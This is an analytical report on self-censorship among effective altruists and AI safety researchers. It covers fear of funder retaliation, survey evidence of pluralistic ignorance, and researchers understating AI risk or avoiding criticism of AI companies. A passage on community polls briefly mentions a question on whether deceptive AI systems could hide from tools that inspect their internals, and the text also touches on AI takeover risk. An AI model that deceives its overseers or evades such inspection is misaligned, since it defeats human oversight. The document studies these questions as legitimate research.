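Participants also alleged actual losses. One had heard that someone was turned down for a job because their public writing showed a lack of commitment to the far future, but the rejected applicant was the only source. Another said that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, had tried to defund a group called Anima over remarks on Facebook. Others disputed this interpretation. The remarks were apparently about Black Lives Matter rather than the evaluator, so if the allegation is accurate, the group was targeted for its politics and not for criticising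 effective altruism.

Employers and funders offered reassurance. A leader of Rethink Priorities said it hired mainly on test tasks and ignored applicants' forum history, and that several of the forum's most highly rated users worked there. Buck Shlegeris argued that people's wish to hide their identities was not strong evidence that they needed to. A critic of his said such assurances gave little reason for confidence, because powerful people had often promised tolerance and then punished dissent.

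The objection is right that a promise not to punish critics is weak evidence. Suppose a grantee thinks there is a 20% chance that her funder is vindictive. If 95% of tolerant funders and 90% of vindictive ones would make the promise, hearing it lowers her estimate only to 19%. But the promise can still be true, and the critic did not show that any of these funders had broken theirs. A hiring process built around test tasks is also better evidence than a promise, because applicants can see what they have to do. However, it does not protect them once they have the job, as the dispute over Šimčikas's email shows.

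### Who is afraid of whom

Many critics report being treated well. One participant in the burner-account dispute had criticised eleven organisations, including CEA and Open Philanthropy, and thought this had been good for him overall. David Thorstad, a philosopher who wrote the blog *Ineffective Altruism*, regularly received invitations to speak at the movement's events. He found effective altruists more open to criticism than many other communities he belonged to, including intellectually serious ones. But he also said that he had sometimes been frightened, could not promise that he would never face sanctions, and did not want to speak for critics in other positions.

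Their experience counts against the idea that effective altruists routinely punish criticism, but critics who had bad experiences may have left or gone quiet. Another philosopher had often criticised parts of the movement and found it stressful every time, even though he was six foot five and seemed confident. He thought that people in power often wrongly assume everyone mostly agrees with them and feels safe to object, because their close colleagues do and people with deeper disagreements stay silent.

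Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research organisation and has also worked as a grantmaker, tried in 2023 to map these fears. His post relied mainly on his own experience and on complaints he had heard from others. He thought that nearly everyone is a little afraid of everyone else, for different reasons:

| Who holds back | Whom they avoid criticising | Gooen's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | Funders and leaders | The few funders tend to share opinions, so upsetting one can feel like a lifetime ban |
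| Funders and leaders | Ordinary members | They are outnumbered, short of time, and look like bullies if they hit back |
| People who could evaluate work on long-term risks | The organisations doing it | They are friends and go to the same conferences |
| Effective altruists | Other movements | They fear trolls and accidentally giving offence |
| Outsiders | Effective altruism | It is large and powerful, and they gain little by helping it |

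Gooen knew many of the funders personally and respected most of them, but they still made him nervous. He thought evaluation was easier in global health because GiveWell was not friends with the charities it evaluated. Moskovitz's complaints the following year fit the second row of the table, since a donor who expects any explanation to provoke an attack also has a reason to keep his views to himself.

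Critics are more exposed than the leaders and funders they criticize, though. Gooen pointed out that leaders have trouble answering critics in public but can act against them in private, a combination he called catastrophic for trust. A funder can ignore an unfair forum post and keep making grants, but a grantee who upsets a funder may get a polite rejection months later and never learn whether the two were connected.

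### Silence when retaliation is rare

Gooen asked whether an employee should risk "the ~3% chance of resentment" for the sake of an honest critique, even if her managers seem very nice. He meant the figure as an illustration and had not measured anything. It is still a useful place to start, because 3% sounds negligible. For a grantee, the calculation is:

**Expected cost = chance of resentment × chance that resentment costs her the grant × value of the grant**

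Suppose that if a grantee signs a critique, there is a 1% chance that a resentful funder will end her $60,000 grant. Her expected cost of signing is then $600. If the critique has a one in fifty chance of preventing a wasted grant of $500,000, its expected value to the community is $10,000. She keeps quiet because she would bear the $600 herself and receive almost none of the $10,000.

A critic has even less reason to sign if, like the reformers, she expects nobody to listen. A commenter on Gooen's post complained that AI safety researchers don't listen to critics either, citing a well-qualified machine-learning researcher whose critical posts had drawn only one or two thoughtful replies.

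Her risk also grows if she speaks up often. If she made twenty critiques, each with an independent 3% chance of causing resentment, she would have a 46% chance of causing resentment at least once and an 18% chance of losing a grant at some point. Someone planning a career in a small field might consider this combined risk as well as the risk from the first critique.

With these numbers, a search for victims could find none even if the danger were real. If 100 grantees held the same critique and all signed it, about one would lose a grant. If only five signed and the other 95 kept quiet, probably none would. The former CEA employee who looked for proof of retaliation and found none had good evidence that it was not frequent, but he could easily have missed a danger of this size. This reasoning does not show that the danger exists, since a search would also find nothing if the true chance were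 zero.

The calculation omits the ways speaking can help a career. If a good critique had a 2% chance of leading to a new grant or job worth $60,000, the expected gain would be $1,200, and she would come out $600 ahead by signing. John Halstead and the participant who had criticised eleven organisations both thought that their criticism had helped them. A skilled writer with a strong argument might therefore benefit from publishing, and could easily underestimate how many people would admire her for it. Someone whose argument is less polished, or whose manager dislikes surprises, might reasonably decide not to publish.

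### Mistaken beliefs about punishment

If the researcher thinks the chance of resentment is 30% when it is really 3%, she will estimate her expected cost at $6,000 instead of $600, and she will stay silent even when signing would have helped her. If many members make the same mistake about each other, this is pluralistic ignorance about how people treat critics.

Suppose 10% of a community's members would privately think less of someone for writing a sincere critique, but members guess on average that 50% would. They overestimate the group's intolerance by 40 percentage points. This could happen even if nearly everyone thinks the critique is wrong and knows that the others do too. So the fear of criticizing could rest on a shared misunderstanding even if the reformers are wrong that many people secretly agree with them.

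Cremer's story may be an example of pluralistic ignorance. The senior scholars expected funders to punish a critical paper, the funders said they wouldn't, and the authors felt the pressure anyway. Shlegeris makes a similar point when he says that people underestimate how forgiving others are. Both, however, depend on taking funders at their word. Most people like to think of themselves as tolerant, and a grantmaker who sincerely promises to judge a critic fairly may still find the critic's next proposal a little less convincing. A survey that asked people how forgiving they are would also need to check how they behave.

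Members could also underestimate how forgiving the average person is and still be right to be afraid. Several people may review a grant application, and one resentful reviewer may be enough to get it rejected. If five reviewers each have an independent 3% chance of resenting the applicant, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them does. Learning that most members are forgiving would not reassure the applicant much if she did not know which five people would review her proposal.

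An exaggerated fear of punishment is hard to correct because critics whose grants are renewed have no particular reason to write about it. People are more interested in reading about a critic who suspects a funder of punishing her, so forum users could hear about most of the suspected cases and hardly any of the renewals. But critics who still hope for another grant may also keep quiet about being punished, so forum users could either overestimate or underestimate how often it happens.

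## What surveys show about privately held disagreement

A survey can test whether a group misjudges its own opinions by asking members for their views and then asking them to guess how the others would answer. In February 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, asked about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers such pairs of questions. (Alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.) The results are still the most direct test of pluralistic ignorance in these communities, but some opinions have probably changed since then, especially about how soon very powerful AI will arrive.

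### What effective altruists expected of each other

AE Studio advertised an anonymous form on the EA Forum. Respondents rated statements that began "I think", mostly on a five-point scale. Later, the form repeated the same statements as claims about what the community as a whole believes.

| Subject | Own answers | Answers for the community |
|---|---|---|
| How promising work on AI risk is, from 1 to 5 | 3.84 on average | 4.43 on average |
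| Longtermist causes, which aim to protect the very long-term future, should be the movement's main focus | About 25% agreed | More than 40% agreed |
| Intelligence is the quality that most helps a person have an impact | A minority chose it | About 2.5 times as many chose it |

AE Studio gives the two averages in a sentence about both AI risk and existential risk in general, so the averages may cover the two causes together. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and research into priorities above AI risk, but thought the community would put AI risk and existential risk at the top. They misjudged that ranking, but some of their other predictions were correct, including that members would name expertise in an important problem as the most valuable thing to acquire.

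Members thought the movement was more committed to AI and the far future than their own answers implied, an error in the direction the reformers of 2023 would have expected. A global health worker who felt like a heretic for doubting the movement's turn towards AI would have found many among these 250 people who shared that doubt.

On average, respondents guessed that others' enthusiasm for AI risk was 0.59 points higher than it was in private, which is pluralistic ignorance by Miller's definition. AE Studio described the mispredictions as a "false consensus effect", but that term refers to people projecting their own opinions onto others. If respondents had done that, those with moderate enthusiasm would have predicted moderate enthusiasm, and they predicted a good deal more. False consensus depends on whether respondents who were keener on AI risk also made higher guesses, which cannot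 be determined from the two averages.

A group can show both pluralistic ignorance and false consensus, but AE Studio did not report the correlation that would reveal false consensus. It published the anonymised answers online in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone could calculate the correlation in an afternoon.

The figure for intelligence is hard to interpret because AE Studio asked which single quality makes a person most effective. Suppose 30% of members choose intelligence, 25% work ethic, 25% the ability to collaborate and 20% people skills. A member who knows these exact shares and has to give one answer for the whole community could reasonably name intelligence, the most common choice. If 75% of members did so, the share naming intelligence as the community's answer would be 2.5 times the share who chose it themselves, even though no one was mistaken.

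The longtermism result has a milder form of this problem. Each respondent gave the community a single rating, so "more than 40%" is probably the share of respondents who thought the community as a whole agreed, not an estimate of the share of members who did. The AI risk result is more robust because, by AE Studio's account, most respondents found the cause "somewhat promising" and overwhelmingly expected the community to call it "very promising". AE Studio suggested that a future survey let people predict the whole spread of answers, which would remove the ambiguity.

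### Whether the guesses were right after all

A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs the much larger EA Survey, objected in the comments that AE Studio's picture of the movement was wrong. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey* reports answers from about 3,000 people in late 2022. Among highly engaged respondents, 47% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, a category that included AI risk, and 13% only to a "neartermist" one such as global poverty. Less engaged respondents leaned neartermist, 31% to 26%.

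AE Studio replied that it had sampled only people who spend more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and that the EA Survey included many people on the fringes. The Rethink Priorities researcher then looked only at people who worked for effective altruist organisations (more than 500) or did direct work on a cause (more than 800). AI risk and biosecurity still came first in both groups.

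A better defence was that the two surveys used different questions. AE Studio asked how promising a cause was, and a respondent can call every cause very promising. Rethink Priorities asked how much priority each cause should have. The critic thought "promising" might suggest something young and undeveloped, which could raise ratings for animal welfare but would hardly do so for global health, one of the movement's oldest causes. AE Studio conceded that Rethink Priorities' figures were a better guide to action, because the sample was much larger and the questions about resources were more precise.

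AE Studio also pointed out that Rethink Priorities had itself found discontent with the emphasis on AI. The critic agreed that a significant minority felt this way, but described the movement as divided into two camps rather than lukewarm overall. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good and 37% disagreed, with answers clustering at two separate points on the scale. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) reports the same pattern in the next survey. Among its roughly 1,850 respondents, AI risk had drawn level with global health as the top-rated cause.

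This matters for pluralistic ignorance because AE Studio's respondents had predicted a movement much like the one Rethink Priorities found. AE Studio treated the resemblance as a reassuring check on its data. It could equally mean that the respondents guessed accurately but were themselves unrepresentative of the movement, in which case nobody misjudged it.

The sample was probably unusual, partly because AE Studio meant this form for people who were not doing technical alignment work. Alignment researchers had their own form, but a respondent guessing what "the EA community as a whole" thinks of AI risk would probably include them. Suppose they make up 15% of active members and all rate AI risk at 5, while everyone else averages 3.84. The true average for the movement would then be 4.01, which closes about 30% of the gap. When a commenter raised the overlap between the two groups, AE Studio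 answered that it had been reluctant to exclude anyone and that its main results held when it filtered the data in different ways.

AE Studio gave $40 to a charity of the respondent's choice for each active effective altruist who took part, and published the totals. Of 164 donations, 81 (49%) went to animal charities and 22 (13%) to funds and organisations working on long-term or catastrophic risks. Respondents to a Rethink Priorities survey taken around the same time had different priorities, wanting to give about 24% of the movement's resources to animals and 39% to AI and other existential risks. The donations may not show which causes people favour most, however, since some people may choose a charity because it is short of money.

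The count of 164 also casts some doubt on AE Studio's reply that its sample consisted almost entirely of highly engaged people. Some of the roughly 80 other respondents may have qualified but answered after 9 March, when the donations stopped. Others probably did not qualify. One forum user complained that she gave away all her income above a cap but did not work five hours a week on any cause, and AE Studio told her it would not exclude her answers.

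A moderate imbalance in who responds could produce the whole longtermism result. If 40% of active members think longtermist causes should come first, but they are half as likely as other members to answer the survey, only 25% of respondents will say so. AE Studio compared newcomers with people who had been involved for longer and found no significant difference in how promising the two groups considered AI risk as a cause. That is some evidence against one kind of imbalance, though how long people have been involved is a weak guide to which cause they work on.

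The survey is weak evidence that effective altruists overestimate each other's enthusiasm for AI risk. But both it and the EA Survey show that many of them doubt the movement's emphasis on AI risk.

### What alignment researchers expected of each other

No larger survey contradicts the alignment results. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports errors on several subjects and one notable success.

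| Subject | Researchers' own answers | What they expected of colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years | Most did not expect it | Most would expect it |
| Alignment work and making AI more capable are mutually exclusive goals | Most disagreed | Colleagues would lean towards agreeing |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | More hopeful than expected | Less hope |
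| Alignment should draw on more disciplines | More than 55% agreed | A lukewarm response |
| Which research directions are promising | Tests of models and work on their inner mechanisms first, theory last | Almost the same ranking |
| Pausing or dramatically slowing AI development | More than 60% agreed | No figure published |

Some alignment research also helps make AI systems more powerful, and a researcher who thinks her colleagues would condemn such work may avoid it or keep quiet about it. Most respondents rejected the statement that research with some chance of advancing capabilities should not be done. If they are typical, most of her colleagues do not feel the disapproval she fears. AE Studio had an interest in this finding because it bore on the company's own research agenda.

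The invented researcher from the start of this report doubts that studying the inner workings of models will ever make AI safe. She assumes that her colleagues value this work, and in 2024 she would have been right. But respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI arrives. Her colleagues could find the work promising compared with the alternatives and still share her doubt that it will be enough.

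AE Studio's survey found that most of the sample supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The published results don't show whether respondents knew they were in the majority, so the survey isn't proof of a hidden consensus for a pause. The question also combined two policies, as a commenter complained, so a researcher who wanted development to slow but opposed a full stop would have agreed. AE Studio replied that it only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable.

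Support for a pause also depended on who counted as a researcher. A commenter used AE Studio's online tool to split the sample and found that about 55% of those who had published a paper were in favour, compared with about 75% of those who had not. He also had doubts about who had responded, because he had filled in the form himself after seeing it promoted in a chat group for AI Safety Camp, a training programme that needed money, and was not sure he deserved to be called an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations from this survey. AE Studio noted that the camp had appealed publicly for funds, which could explain its popularity, and that only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with it.

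Another critic abandoned the form halfway because it was long and asked things he did not care about. He expected that the people who finished it would be junior, place a low value on their time and often not work in the field full-time. He also thought few established researchers would answer candidly for an unfamiliar company. AE Studio pointed out that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for over a year, and 18% led or helped lead an organisation. It added that the donation was worth about $160 per hour of a respondent's time.

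These figures partly answer the objection. Respondents with funding and a year's experience are not just curious bystanders, but they could still be fairly junior, and most respondents were under 30. AE Studio also listed two dozen of their employers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though an employer needed only one respondent to be listed. When a commenter on the recruitment post asked who counted as an alignment researcher, AE Studio encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to take part. If the sample was junior, respondents may have been guessing correctly about senior people with shorter timelines and stricter views on capabilities. AE Studio found that its main results held up when it filtered the sample in various ways, but filtering can't account for people who never responded.

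### Other fields make similar mistakes

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) avoided several of these problems. It surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. The target population was the 6,323 people who had written at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years, so respondents knew whose views they were predicting. For each statement, they chose one of five ranges for the percentage of that group who would agree, so they didn't have to assign a single opinion to a divided field.

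Only 327 people responded, about 5% of the target population, and Americans were overrepresented. Respondents greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that making existing systems bigger would solve practically any important problem in the field. They also greatly underestimated how many wanted to learn more from neighbouring disciplines, much as the alignment researchers did two years later.

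Michael and colleagues attribute such errors to researchers learning about their field from people similar to themselves and from people who are already prominent or controversial. The respondents were language researchers, mostly at universities, and they misjudged each other badly. A misprediction among effective altruists can therefore be explained without appealing to the influence of powerful funders.

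*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems with experiences of their own, shows that errors in guessing peers' views can differ between groups. Experts in AI research and policy guessed on average that their group's median answer to a question about timing would be 32%, but it was 50%. Experts on digital minds underestimated their group's median by 8.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Forecasters overestimated their peers' confidence.

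The paper gives two possible explanations for the underestimates. Respondents may have believed they had insights that their peers lacked. Alternatively, the survey may have attracted people who expect digital minds unusually soon, and respondents may not have allowed for this. In that case, they could have been right about their profession's views and wrong only about who took the survey.

### Being wrong without being silenced

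Even if respondents did misjudge the community's views, this does not show that anyone was afraid to speak. AE Studio did not report asking whether people had hidden their views, and it offered an explanation that does not require hiding. The causes that receive the most money matched what respondents thought the community believed more closely than what they believed themselves. A member who sees Open Philanthropy's spending on AI may wrongly conclude that most effective altruists share its priorities, even if her colleagues have openly disagreed with the funder.

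Respondents also made mistakes about harmless subjects. They underestimated support for the views that a strong work ethic matters and that alignment needs more psychologists, though expressing either is unlikely to lose anyone a grant. If fear were the main cause, the errors should be largest for the opinions that are most dangerous to express, but AE Studio did not make this comparison. The researchers' accurate guesses about research directions fit a simpler explanation, which is that people can see what their colleagues choose to work on but may never hear about their private hopes and timelines.

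Still, an innocent mistake about what others believe can later lead people to stay silent. Michael and colleagues give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the field does not value it. Nobody has threatened her, and a better estimate of her colleagues' opinions might change her mind. An effective altruist who overestimates the movement's commitment to AI could withhold a critique for the same reason.

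To find out whether this happens, a survey would need a third question, about what people have said in public and why. Vasco Grilo polled people about pressure to keep quiet, but only twelve responded, and their answers were public.

### Discontent after FTX

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists twice about the FTX collapse but did not ask them what they thought other members would say. The first survey, in December 2022, had 1,312 respondents, according to *FTX Community Response Survey Results*. The second ran from December 2023 to January 2024, and its results come from 398 people.

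| Statement | Survey | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The community has responded well to the crisis so far | 2022 | 47% | 21% |
| I want the community to look very different as a result | 2022 | 39% | 42% |
| I want the community to change more than it already has | 2023–24 | 46% | 26% |
| Effective altruism has a vacuum of leadership | 2023–24 | 41% | 22% |

A few weeks after the first survey closed, the reformers published their post, which told readers "You are not alone". This was true for anyone who wanted a very different movement, since about two in five respondents wanted one too. But the survey question did not specify the kind of difference, so people who wanted stricter financial controls, elected leaders, or less talk of diversity could all agree with it. The later figure of 46% doesn't show that desire for change had grown, because wanting some further change is a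 weaker demand than wanting a very different community.

In the first survey, 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders. More engaged respondents were more worried than others about leaders and central organisations, though less inclined to want a very different community. They would have the most to lose by offending a leader, so their answers are a reason not to dismiss distrust as limited to people on the margins. Their answers don't show whether they hid this distrust from colleagues, and effective altruists were criticising their leaders on the forum under their own names throughout that winter.

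The second survey asked people to explain any dissatisfaction in their own words, and 304 did. The reasons they most often called very important were the movement's choice of causes (22%), its leadership (20%) and problems with diversity and inclusion (19%). Rethink Priorities sorted the answers into eight categories, none of which was specifically about fear of speaking. The category covering groupthink, overconfidence and too much deference was not among the five most common.

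Respondents could have mentioned fear of retaliation in answer to the survey's open question, so its absence from the coded categories is modest evidence that it was not a leading grievance. However, the coders could have filed such remarks under leadership or funding, and people who had already left in frustration were unlikely to respond.

In the second survey, 31% said they had stopped referring to "EA" after FTX while still promoting its projects or ideas. They were hiding the connection from outsiders for the sake of reputation, which doesn't show whether they disagreed with other effective altruists.

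The same survey shows how much recruitment can affect results. Rethink Priorities emailed people who had taken an earlier survey and also posted an announcement on the forum. Respondents who came through the email were more satisfied than those who came by other routes, mainly the forum, and were less likely to mention most kinds of complaint. AE Studio recruited almost entirely through forum posts, so its sample may also have over-represented dissatisfied people.

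### Panels, leaders and forum voters

More recent polls compare the views of different groups, rather than comparing a group's views with its members' guesses about them. On 30 July 2026 the staff of CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, opened a set of polls on the EA Forum. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) explained that people they had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. Some of those intuitions must have been wrong, but the errors may have cancelled out if they were in different directions. Pluralistic ignorance requires a shared error, and the polls cannot show whether there was one because CaML did not ask voters to guess what others thought.

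CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* asked a panel of 14 researchers to answer privately most of the questions it had put to forum users, who cast 1,444 votes over 15 polls, or about 96 per poll. The two groups differed most on s-risks, the danger that AI leads to astronomical amounts of suffering. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel leaned towards the view that extra work on s-risks is more valuable than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while forum voters leaned against it (−1.2).

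Howie Lempel, a commenter, suggested that the panel's makeup could explain this gap, which might otherwise look like a difference between what experts say in private and what the community says in public. He counted about seven of the 14 panellists as mainly concerned with animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and doubted that anyone would describe nearly half of alignment's core researchers that way. If those seven averaged +3.6 and the other seven averaged −1.2, the same as the forum, the whole panel would average +1.2. CaML accepted the criticism and offered to put the caveat at the top of its report.

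The two groups also differed on whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide from tools that inspect their inner workings. Among forum voters, 84% thought they would, while the panel was split, with some panellists saying it would depend on the details. Participants commonly complained that the questions were vague. One forum user told CaML that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how it defined the terms, and another had to change a vote after learning what a question meant. Two people can therefore seem to disagree only because they interpreted a question differently.

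A survey of more senior people took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that CEA runs for leaders in the field. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, so leaders in AI safety disagree about how large the risk is.

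Asked where the community should put more resources, 43 of the 59 attendees surveyed wanted more work on the danger that people use AI to seize power. The group as a whole leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger that AI itself takes over, which has long been the field's central concern. The organisers called this perhaps the most surprising result. Part of the explanation may be that some attendees took the total budget as fixed and marked down whatever already received the most. Those who expected AGI after 2032 accounted for most of the lean.

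One commenter objected to calling the attendees the leaders of AI safety. He said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the guests and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the results showed a wide range of opinion. Both can be right, because a group can hold a wide range of opinions and still leave out the people who disagree with it most. Another commenter proposed judging such an event by whether it invites the strongest critics from each rival school of thought, and guessed that this one would get a middling score.

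## What AI safety researchers hold back about risk and AI companies

A researcher who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may give officials a lower probability so that they take her seriously. She may avoid criticising a company because she needs access to its models, has friends there or hopes to work there. She may also have signed a contract that forbids criticism. In each case outsiders don't learn what she thinks, but the remedies differ, because a contract would still bind her even if she were willing to speak out.

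### Understating the danger

A researcher who took a survey about AI in August 2020 later described feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities, although the survey was probably anonymous. The researcher worried that answering 65% for outcomes that they guessed many reputable effective altruists would put at only 10% would make the community look weird, but entered the true figures anyway. After two conversations with people who might dislike high numbers, the same person had also noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low numbers when estimating how soon transformative AI would arrive. A survey that asks people whether they have hidden their views would miss this kind of understatement.

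If many researchers understate their public estimates in this way, anonymous estimates should be higher than signed ones. In 2021 an anonymised survey asked 44 people at AI companies and research institutes how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
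| Everyone | 40% | 30% |
| Staff of MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| Staff of OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| Everyone except MIRI staff and people who named no employer | 28% | 26% |

These numbers were higher than most of the roughly 15 earlier estimates that one reader had collected, which seems to support the suspicion. However, some of the lower estimates also came from anonymous surveys. One, with 75 respondents, found a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, even though its question covered more kinds of AI catastrophe. MIRI employees made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. The second survey also offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have led people to give lower estimates. The difference between the two anonymous surveys is large enough to hide any effect of social pressure, so the uneasy researcher's account is still better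 evidence than the averages.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, two founders of Conjecture, thought many of their colleagues were deliberately understating the danger. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they wrote that they had too often heard the argument that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but is infeasible, so one should ask for something feasible, and that asking for too much would damage one's credibility. People who reason this way avoid outright lies but are tactical about what they reveal. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief is lying if it predictably makes other people believe something false, whatever the speaker's intentions.

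Leahy and Alfour's main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company promises in advance to add safeguards or pause if its models become dangerous in specified ways. They said that many researchers loudly praised these policies while privately believing that a saner world would stop. As a result, they said, people kept telling them that they were a minority within AI safety. In effect, they were accusing these researchers of causing pluralistic ignorance by staying silent for tactical reasons.

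Researchers could give officials a false impression of their views without saying anything false. Suppose 60 of 100 researchers would prefer to stop AI development but think a stop is politically hopeless. If all 100 publicly endorse scaling policies and none mentions stopping, an official who reads everything they have written will reasonably conclude that experts do not want a stop.

A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay objected that advocating a second-best policy is not dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she does not misrepresent her preference elsewhere. This is a good defence of compromise, but it does not apply to a researcher who lets the official keep believing that the second-best policy is all she wants.

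It is harder to establish whether there were many such researchers, because Leahy and Alfour relied on private conversations. They criticised Paul Christiano most directly, calling his silence the loudest. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team had promoted scaling policies. He replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that coordinating to do so would be costly and politically difficult.

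Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher friendly with many of the people the essay criticised, thought it attributed a belief to them that they did not hold. Many of them expected measures short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%. He also pointed out that "pause" can mean several things. A halt to training larger models might achieve little if chips and algorithms kept improving, while a halt to chip production would achieve more but be extremely hard to arrange. He thought this complexity was a major reason people did not simply call for a pause. He still agreed that AI companies and other organisations should state their views clearly, and found it "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to gain power.

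Leahy and Alfour weakened their own case by reporting that some people who claimed to favour a stop turned out, when pressed, to want to keep racing. An unknown number of their supposed hidden allies therefore did not support a stop. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, added that accusing people of bad faith makes it nearly impossible to discuss anything with them. A researcher who had kept quiet for tactical reasons would also have had little incentive to admit it to someone who called her a liar.

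The critics of scaling policies had reason to doubt that companies would keep to them. By September 2026, Anthropic had removed its pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). But people who supported the policy in 2023 could have sincerely expected the company to keep the pledge.

### Whether bluntness works

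In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025), the president of MIRI, argued that holding back also fails as a tactic. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. They still softened their message, and the boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his or her own worries were much bigger and included a superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

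Soares's other evidence came from his forthcoming book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares disclosed that he had selected this evidence, and that most famous people who got unsolicited emails did not reply, while most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it, so politicians may be misjudging each other in the same way as researchers.

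A LessWrong user who helped choose the site's featured posts found the argument only moderately convincing, because the best quotations from a book's admirers are not a representative sample. The user also admitted they had sometimes been more cautious about AI in public than they now wished, and said other people's warnings had contributed.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The friend, who helped write the bill, thought it had failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that a weaker version might have passed. Soares thought politicians saw the bill as an attempt to burden an ordinary industry, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. He conceded that the veto fitted both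 explanations.

In the comments, Buck Shlegeris defended restraint. He believed a stricter bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass, and asked which opponents it could have won over. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but to have a better effect on public debate. They therefore partly disagreed about what the bill was for. Advisers have a reason to be discreet if they want a law passed this year, but not if they want officials to understand the danger.

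Shlegeris also thought that officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. If he is right, the people who spoke bluntly in 2025 may have been well received because of their timing rather than their bluntness. Soares replied that officials' interest had already surprised him in 2023, and that blunt speakers had helped to change opinion since then.

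Shlegeris thought people should state their concerns plainly, without hiding any, but make clear which ones a listener might find surprising. Someone who hears a contentious claim presented as obvious may feel unable to question it. He also doubted that the drafters of SB 1047 lacked conviction, since the ones he knew were happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints.

Advocates of gradual persuasion argue that listeners first need a problem they can already see. One commenter suggested starting with lost jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and raising extinction later. Another commenter, who had spent about a year at the campaign group PauseAI, used to agree but now wanted every campaign to lead with extinction. PauseAI had persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, and had gained no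 recruits. One failed appeal to artists is weak evidence about how to talk to senators, but it is a rare case of someone trying the gradual approach and reporting the result.

In one exchange, a commenter who put the risk at around 25% said he could not honestly tell people that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because some ways of stopping would make things worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but got something they had not wanted. Another user replied that many researchers wish development would stop but are unsure how, and end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter agreed that this was an easy mistake and said he had sometimes made it. He planned to say more consistently that he wished people would not build the technology.

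This is a better standard than full bluntness or full discretion. An adviser can choose which policy to recommend and which danger to mention first. But if the official would be astonished to learn her private estimate of the risk, she has given a false impression of what she and experts like her believe.

### Staying on good terms with companies

A researcher can speak frankly about the risk of extinction but say nothing about the company most likely to cause it. In an undated blog post, *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus reported that many people in AI safety consciously limit their public criticism of the leading companies to keep good relations with them, and that many had said so to Brangus directly. The account is second-hand and names nobody, but it describes motives that people admitted to rather than a critic's guesses.

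One reason for such caution is that researchers who study how large models work may need companies to give them access, sometimes before release. Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities depend on this access even more. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side". Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) also reported that some testers now had days instead of weeks to examine a model, and Chan thought this dependence led to problems such as short testing windows. Testers who refuse the companies' money, as METR does, still need access. A law requiring companies to admit qualified testers would do more to make testers candid than urging them to be brave.

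The prospect of a job may have a similar effect. *Opinionated take on EA and AI safety*, a forum post, suggested that many safety advocates quietly hope to work at Anthropic or another leading company and "will not publicly denounce a future employer". A researcher made the same argument in 2024 and thought that strong criticism therefore came mainly from people who had given up on such a job. The creator of AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on safety, partly disagreed, saying that senior people in AI safety had been overwhelmingly positive about the site, though he knew that unhappy ones might not have written to him. He accepted that people often keep criticism private because they fear the consequences for themselves, their organisations or their associates.

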